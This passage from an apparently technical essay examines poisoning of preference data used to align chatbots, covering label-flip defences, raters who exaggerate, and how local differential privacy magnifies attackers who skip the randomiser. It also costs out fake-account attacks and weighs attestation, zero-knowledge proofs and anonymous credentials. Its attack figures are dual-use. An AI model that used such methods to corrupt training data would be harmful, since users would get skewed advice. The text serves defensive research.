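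Other methods can also mistake honest dissent for error. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes estimating, for each record, the probability that the label was flipped. When that estimate is above 50%, training can push the model towards the answer the rater rejected. If the estimate is wrong and the rater was an honest dissenter, her label then counts as a vote for the majority, which is worse for her than having it deleted. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports a method that found 70% of flipped labels when some of the flips were on close calls, and 98% when all were on clear-cut ones. But the method's settings came from a sample of labels known to be correct, and no such sample exists for a question about religion.

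Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, don't try to identify the false labels at all. They study a simplified model that scores each answer by a weighted sum of its features. In that model, flipping a label always changes the record's pull by the same amount, which depends only on how much the two answers differ. The developer can therefore calculate in advance how much damage each flip could do, and remove the $K$ records with the greatest potential. If at most $K$ of the $N$ labels are false, those that remain can shift the average pull by no more than

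$$\frac{K\,\delta}{N-K},$$

where $\delta$ is the most damage that any one remaining record could do. The removal itself causes a further error, because most of the discarded records are genuine.

Yang, Xu and Lai tested this with 30% of 160,000 labels flipped. When the attacker had flipped exactly the most damaging records, removing them cut the resulting model's distance from a cleanly trained one by nearly 90%. Against an attacker with a particular target, removal combined with a penalty for drifting from the starting point did only 9% better than the penalty alone. The guarantee no longer holds if the developer sets $K$ too low, and setting it too high discards good data. The method removes the records whose two answers differ most, so a choice between full advice on sertraline and a one-line refusal might be among the first removed. The proof also doesn't cover the neural networks that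 developers train.

### Leaving raters little to gain by exaggerating

Some raters overstate their views to counter everyone else's, without being careless or hostile. Suppose five people rate from 0 to 10 how cautious a chatbot should be about medicines, and their honest answers are 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8, which average 5. If the most cautious person says 10 instead of 8, she raises the average to 5.4. If the developer uses the median, or middle answer, the result stays at 5 however far she exaggerates. She can change it only by answering below 5, which would move the result further from the 8 she wants.

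In 1980 the economist Hervé Moulin worked out which rules never reward lying. They require opinions to lie along a single scale, with each person less satisfied the further the result is from her own view. Someone who wants either a full answer or a flat refusal, and dislikes anything in between, might still gain by lying. Gibbard and Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that when there are three or more options in no natural order, people can sometimes gain by lying under any voting rule that doesn't rely on chance or let one person decide. Even if everyone were honest, no rule for combining their rankings could meet a few basic conditions of fairness all at once, according to Arrow's theorem of 1950, which Lambert cites.

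When raters choose between two answers by majority vote, none of them has a reason to lie if the vote affects only that choice. In alignment training, the vote also affects answers to other prompts, because the reward model applies what it learns from one prompt to others. A rater who thinks chatbots are too timid might vote for a reckless answer about fireworks to get franker answers about medicines.

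The median can also fail to reflect a minority's preferences. If nearly all the hearing raters in the earlier example want little about sign language and all 40 deaf raters want a lot, the median falls among the hearing raters' answers, however strongly the deaf raters feel. The developer could take a separate median for each group, but only if it knew which raters were deaf.

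## Does protecting privacy make hostile feedback harder to resist?

Separate medians for each group and caps on each person's ratings work only if the developer knows something about who answered, and privacy methods often remove that knowledge. Under local privacy, people's devices add noise before the collector receives anything, and the calculation that removes the noise also gives a liar's report more weight.

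### How the correction magnifies a lie

Suppose that 100,000 people each say which of two answers they prefer, and 60% prefer A. An attacker takes over 2,000 accounts, whose owners were split like everyone else, and makes them all report B. Without privacy protection, A gets 58,800 votes, so the estimate falls from 60% to 58.8%.

Now suppose that each device uses randomised response, which reverses some labels by chance. At $\varepsilon = 1$, a device reports the true choice 73.1% of the time, so about 54.6% of the 98,000 honest reports name A. The attackers have altered their devices to skip the randomising step and send B every time. The collector therefore sees A in 53.5% of all reports, and corrects for the expected noise:

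$$\hat s = \frac{0.535-0.269}{0.731-0.269}\approx 0.576 .$$

The division stretches the honest raters' faint signal back to its true size, and it stretches the attackers' reports by the same factor. If $p$ is the probability of a true report, that factor is

$$c(\varepsilon)=\frac{1}{2p-1}=\frac{e^{\varepsilon}+1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1},$$

or about 2.2 at $\varepsilon = 1$ and 20 at $\varepsilon = 0.1$. At the stricter setting, only 50.5% of honest reports name A, and 2,000 attackers are enough to reverse the result.

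| Privacy | Estimated share for A with 2,000 attackers | Attackers needed to reverse the majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 16,700 |
| ε = 2 | 58.5% | 13,200 |
| ε = 1 | 57.6% | 8,500 |
| ε = 0.5 | 55.7% | 4,700 |
| ε = 0.1 | 39.8% | 990 |

At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, random noise causes a typical error of only about 3 percentage points, so the developer would see a seemingly clear majority for B. If false accounts cost $100 each, reversing the majority would cost about $1.7 million without privacy and $99,000 with it.

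The attackers gain this advantage only by skipping the randomiser. If their devices randomise properly, the attackers can lie only about their preferences. Some of their reports then come out as A, the correction works as intended, and the expected estimate stays at 58.8% for every $\varepsilon$.

The same thing happens in training. In the sertraline example, replacing a true report with a false one raised the corrected loss at $\varepsilon = 1$ from −0.27 to 1.90, a change of about 2.2. The ordinary loss changes by exactly 1. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the corrected loss would change by 20, so switching one report would affect training as much as switching 20 would without privacy.

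### Can a better local method avoid this?

Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019), in *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, proved that it can't, at least when each person sends a single message and the collector asks nothing further. If $m$ of $n$ people are hostile and the question has two answers, the error that no such method can rule out is of the order of

$$\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}+\frac{m}{n}\right)$$

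for small $\varepsilon$. Attackers who could lie only about their preferences would add just $m/n$.

The proof starts from the fact that further processing the output of randomised response can produce any private message about a yes-or-no fact. An attack that works on randomised response therefore works on every other method. Cheu and colleagues then show that the attackers' reports, mixed with honest ones, can look like those of an honest population with different opinions. In the example at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, A appears in 49.5% of reports, just as it would if everyone were honest and 39.8% preferred A. No statistical filter can reliably separate the two cases using the reports alone.

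The formal theorem requires at least 931 people, of whom at most an eighth are hostile. It guarantees only that every possible method has at least a 1-in-78 chance of a large error in at least one of two cases, under attack or without one. The chance can be much higher for a particular method. In the example, the attack on ordinary randomised response succeeds nearly every time.

Questions with more possible answers are more vulnerable. When a collector estimates how common each of $d$ answers is, the attackers' effect can grow by a further factor of about $\sqrt d$. Four chatbot replies can be ranked in 24 ways, so collecting rankings instead of single choices could make the attack about five times as strong, ignoring constants. If each device sends a noisy yes or no for every option, the factor rises to $d$. The most resistant designs generally compress each person's report to a single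 bit.

### Lying before or after the noise

Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, extended this comparison to RLHF and DPO. They bound how far the trained model's average reward falls short of the best possible. If the attacker controls a share $\alpha$ of the labels and the collected answers are varied enough, the bounds are

$$K\left(\frac{c(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}+\alpha\right)\ \text{for false labels before the noise},\qquad K\left(\frac{c(\varepsilon)}{\sqrt n}+c(\varepsilon)\,\alpha\right)\ \text{after it}.$$

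Here $K$ stands for everything else. With 100,000 labels, 2% of them false, and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the expression in brackets is about 0.08 if the attacker acts before the noise is added and 0.46 if the attacker acts afterward. Collecting more labels shrinks only the $\sqrt n$ term, so it doesn't remove the attacker's effect unless the share of false labels also falls.

The analysis covers even an attacker who can inspect the whole dataset before choosing which labels to change. But it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features (or, for DPO, makes a matching assumption about the model), and real language models are more complicated. When the answers are less varied, $\sqrt\alpha$ replaces $\alpha$ in both bounds, and the extra factor remains.

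Zhou and colleagues also ran a small experiment with GPT-2 Large, using 1,697 financial questions written by GPT-4o, with the lower-risk answer always marked as preferred. They corrupted 10% of the labels and had another model compare the trained model's answers with those from before preference training. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the trained model won 64.4% of comparisons when the corruption came before the noise and 58.6% when it came after, compared with 65.8% without corruption. The order matters because the device has a 38% chance of reversing each label, which can correct a label that was already false but not one falsified afterwards. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the win rates were 69.6% and 65.4%, but repeated runs varied by about 5 points, so that gap could be chance.

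In a concurrent paper, *SquareχPO*, an overlapping team (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) dropped the assumption of a weighted sum and replaced DPO's loss with the squared difference between the predicted and reported choices. DPO's loss has no upper limit, so a single false label can have a very large effect, whereas the squared difference is never more than 1 without privacy protection. They also assumed a weaker attacker, who corrupts each label with a fixed probability and can't pick the most damaging ones. Corruption after the privacy noise was added was again worse than corruption before it.

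*Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment* (Weng, He and Zhou, 2025) then showed that this method does better than the earlier proof had suggested. The method's loss from corruption grows in proportion to $\alpha$ if the corruption comes before the noise, and to $c(\varepsilon)\alpha$ if it comes after. Known limits for a simpler learning problem show that no method can improve on these growth rates. The developer doesn't need to know $\alpha$ or whether the corruption came before or after the noise. The paper also proved similar bounds for training in which new feedback arrives as the model changes.

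These bounds show how damage grows, but not how large it would be for a real chatbot. They include a constant that grows as $e^{2R}$, where $R$ is the largest possible reward, and this constant is already about 400 when $R$ is 3. Weng and colleagues leave open what happens with the logarithmic loss that DPO normally uses, and what happens when the model is nonlinear and attackers choose labels after seeing the data.

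### When privacy limits poisoning

In central differential privacy, a trusted collector receives the true choices and adds noise to the result. For the 100,000 raters at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the noise in the published number who prefer A could have a standard deviation of about 14 people, or 0.014 percentage points of the estimated share. The attackers still pull the estimate down to 58.8%, but the privacy protection gives them no extra influence. In *SquareχPO*, Zhou and colleagues prove a similar result for alignment, in which the errors from central privacy and corruption simply add. Their algorithm for this case is too slow to use in practice.

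Central privacy can protect against poisoning because it limits each person's influence, including an attacker's. Suppose that, without an attack, training has a 1-in-1,000 chance of producing a model that recommends a particular seller's supplement. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$ for each account and $\delta = 0$, then $m$ false accounts can multiply that chance by at most $e^{m\varepsilon}$. One account can raise it to at most 1.1 in 1,000, and ten can raise it to at most 2.7 in 1,000, but the limit for 50 accounts is about 15%. With 70 accounts the limit exceeds 100%, so it provides no protection. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the same happens with only seven accounts.

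In Hillel and colleagues' experiment with fake financial news, 100 corrupted ratings raised how often the model chose a false headline from 34% to 73%. For the privacy guarantee alone to rule out such a rise, each rating would need a privacy budget below about 0.008, whereas the strictest budget in the alignment experiments described earlier was 0.1. Protecting each person instead of each rating would help if a few people had submitted all 100 ratings, but not if the ratings came from 100 accounts.

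These are worst-case limits, so private training may resist attacks better in practice. DP-SGD clips each record's gradient, so one hostile record can't push the model further than an honest one can, and the added noise may mask the effect of a few hostile records. But if 2,000 attackers push in the same direction, their effects add up just as those of 2,000 honest people would. A privacy budget strict enough to stop ten attackers would also limit what the model could learn from ten honest patients with a rare disease.

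### Finding the liars

Noise also makes attackers harder to identify. Suppose every honest rater prefers A, because B contains dangerous advice, and 2,000 attackers report B. Without noise, every report for B comes from an attacker. With randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$, about 26,400 honest devices also report B, so attackers account for 7% of the reports for B. A filter that removed everyone who reported B would remove about 13 honest raters for each attacker.

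The noise also makes test questions less useful. Earlier, 20 questions were enough to separate a careful rater, who is right 90% of the time, from someone clicking at random. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the careful rater's noisy reports are right only 68% of the time, so the developer would need about 125 questions for the same reliability. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, it would need more than 11,000. The developer could exempt test questions from the noise, but the device would then have to distinguish them from other questions, and a dishonest rater might find out which they were.

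A developer also can't simply add a defence designed for unprotected labels. Yang and colleagues' defence against flipped labels needs an upper limit on how many are flipped. Randomised response at $\varepsilon = 1$ itself flips about 27,000 of 100,000 labels, so a developer who applied the defence directly would have to set that limit far above the 2,000 labels that the attackers control.

Federated training, which keeps the data on people's devices, has a similar conflict. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Privacy My Cloak*, note earlier evidence that differential privacy can limit poisoning, but find that its noise can also hide malicious updates from filters. Secure aggregation hides the individual updates altogether. Suppose three devices are meant to send 5, 2 and 4, but the last sends 400 instead. The server receives only the total, 407, so it can't tell which device sent the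 bad value.

Hiding raters' identities makes hostile feedback harder to resist, even without any noise. If every label arrives without an ID, the developer can't notice that one account always favours the same supplement, remove that account's other labels, or stop its owner from continuing. Giving each account a random ID would make all of this possible, but it would also make raters easier to profile. Deleting the IDs after the checks would reduce that risk but prevent the developer from investigating a problem that appeared later.

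### Proving that a device followed the rules

The most direct remedy is to stop attackers from skipping the randomiser. Cheu and colleagues suggest software attestation, in which a device proves which program it is running, usually with a key built into its hardware. Attestation would bring the estimate in the example back to 58.8%, but it excludes people whose devices lack the hardware and fails if an attacker extracts the key.

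Cryptography offers an alternative that doesn't depend on trusting the device. Suppose a rater's device prepares 100 sealed digital answers, 73 with her true choice and 27 with the opposite one, in random order. The collector opens one and never sees the rest. The device also supplies a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the split is either 73 to 27 or 27 to 73 without revealing which, or anything else about the answers. An honest rater gets almost exactly the protection of $\varepsilon = 1$, and an attacker can't choose B for all 100 answers. This method requires more computation and communication for every label.

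A similar proof can show that a hidden update in federated training is no larger than an agreed limit. The server could then reject the 400 without seeing the other numbers. The proof doesn't show whether an update is malicious, so many small malicious updates could still pass.

None of these proofs stops someone from lying about a preference, or from doing so through many accounts.

### One account for each person

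Anonymous credentials could limit how many accounts each person opens. An issuer checks someone's passport once and gives her a secret digital credential. When she joins a rating project, her device combines the secret with the project's name to produce a pseudonym, and proves that it did so correctly without revealing who she is. If she joins the same project again, she gets the same pseudonym, so the platform can refuse the second account or cap her ratings. She gets a different pseudonym on each project, and the companies running the projects can't link them.

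This would work well against one person who invents 990 people, but less well against someone who pays 990 real people for their credentials. The trade in Outlier accounts suggests that some people would sell theirs. Tying each credential to a phone's secure hardware would make it harder to pass on, though a seller could hand over the phone or follow the buyer's instructions. The issuer should delete identity documents after checking them. People without passports would need another way to qualify.

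Credentials make an attack harder and let the developer apply the privacy budget to each person instead of each account, but they don't reduce the magnification in local privacy. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 990 real people who skip the randomiser can still outweigh a 20-point majority among 100,000, so the developer also needs proof that reports were randomised correctly.

### Adding less noise, or adding it later

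A developer could avoid most of the magnification by having each device add less noise. Secure aggregation makes this possible, and so does shuffling, in which an intermediary mixes everyone's reports so that the collector can't tell who sent which. Both methods hide each report among the others, so each needs less noise. Cheu and colleagues consider such methods much more resistant to manipulation than local privacy, but developers still need defences. *Defense against Poisoning Attacks under Shuffle-DP* (2026) addresses that problem for shuffling.

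The annotation company could also collect the true labels, randomise them itself, and send only the noisy ones to the laboratory. Raters could then lie only before the noise was added, and the company could use the true labels to check accounts for fraud. But raters would have to trust the company with their true labels, and a theft like the one at Mercor could expose those labels.

Protected hardware of the kind Google uses for its keyboard might reduce that risk. Inside the hardware, a publicly inspectable program could compare accounts, apply caps and remove suspicious labels, then release only a result with central privacy. The filtering would have to count towards the privacy budget. For example, if the program drops everyone who disagrees with the majority, one extra rater could tip a close vote and change which other people's labels it removes. Noise calculated for one person's label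 alone would then be too small. A fixed cap on each person's ratings avoids this, because one person's ratings never determine whether the program keeps someone else's.
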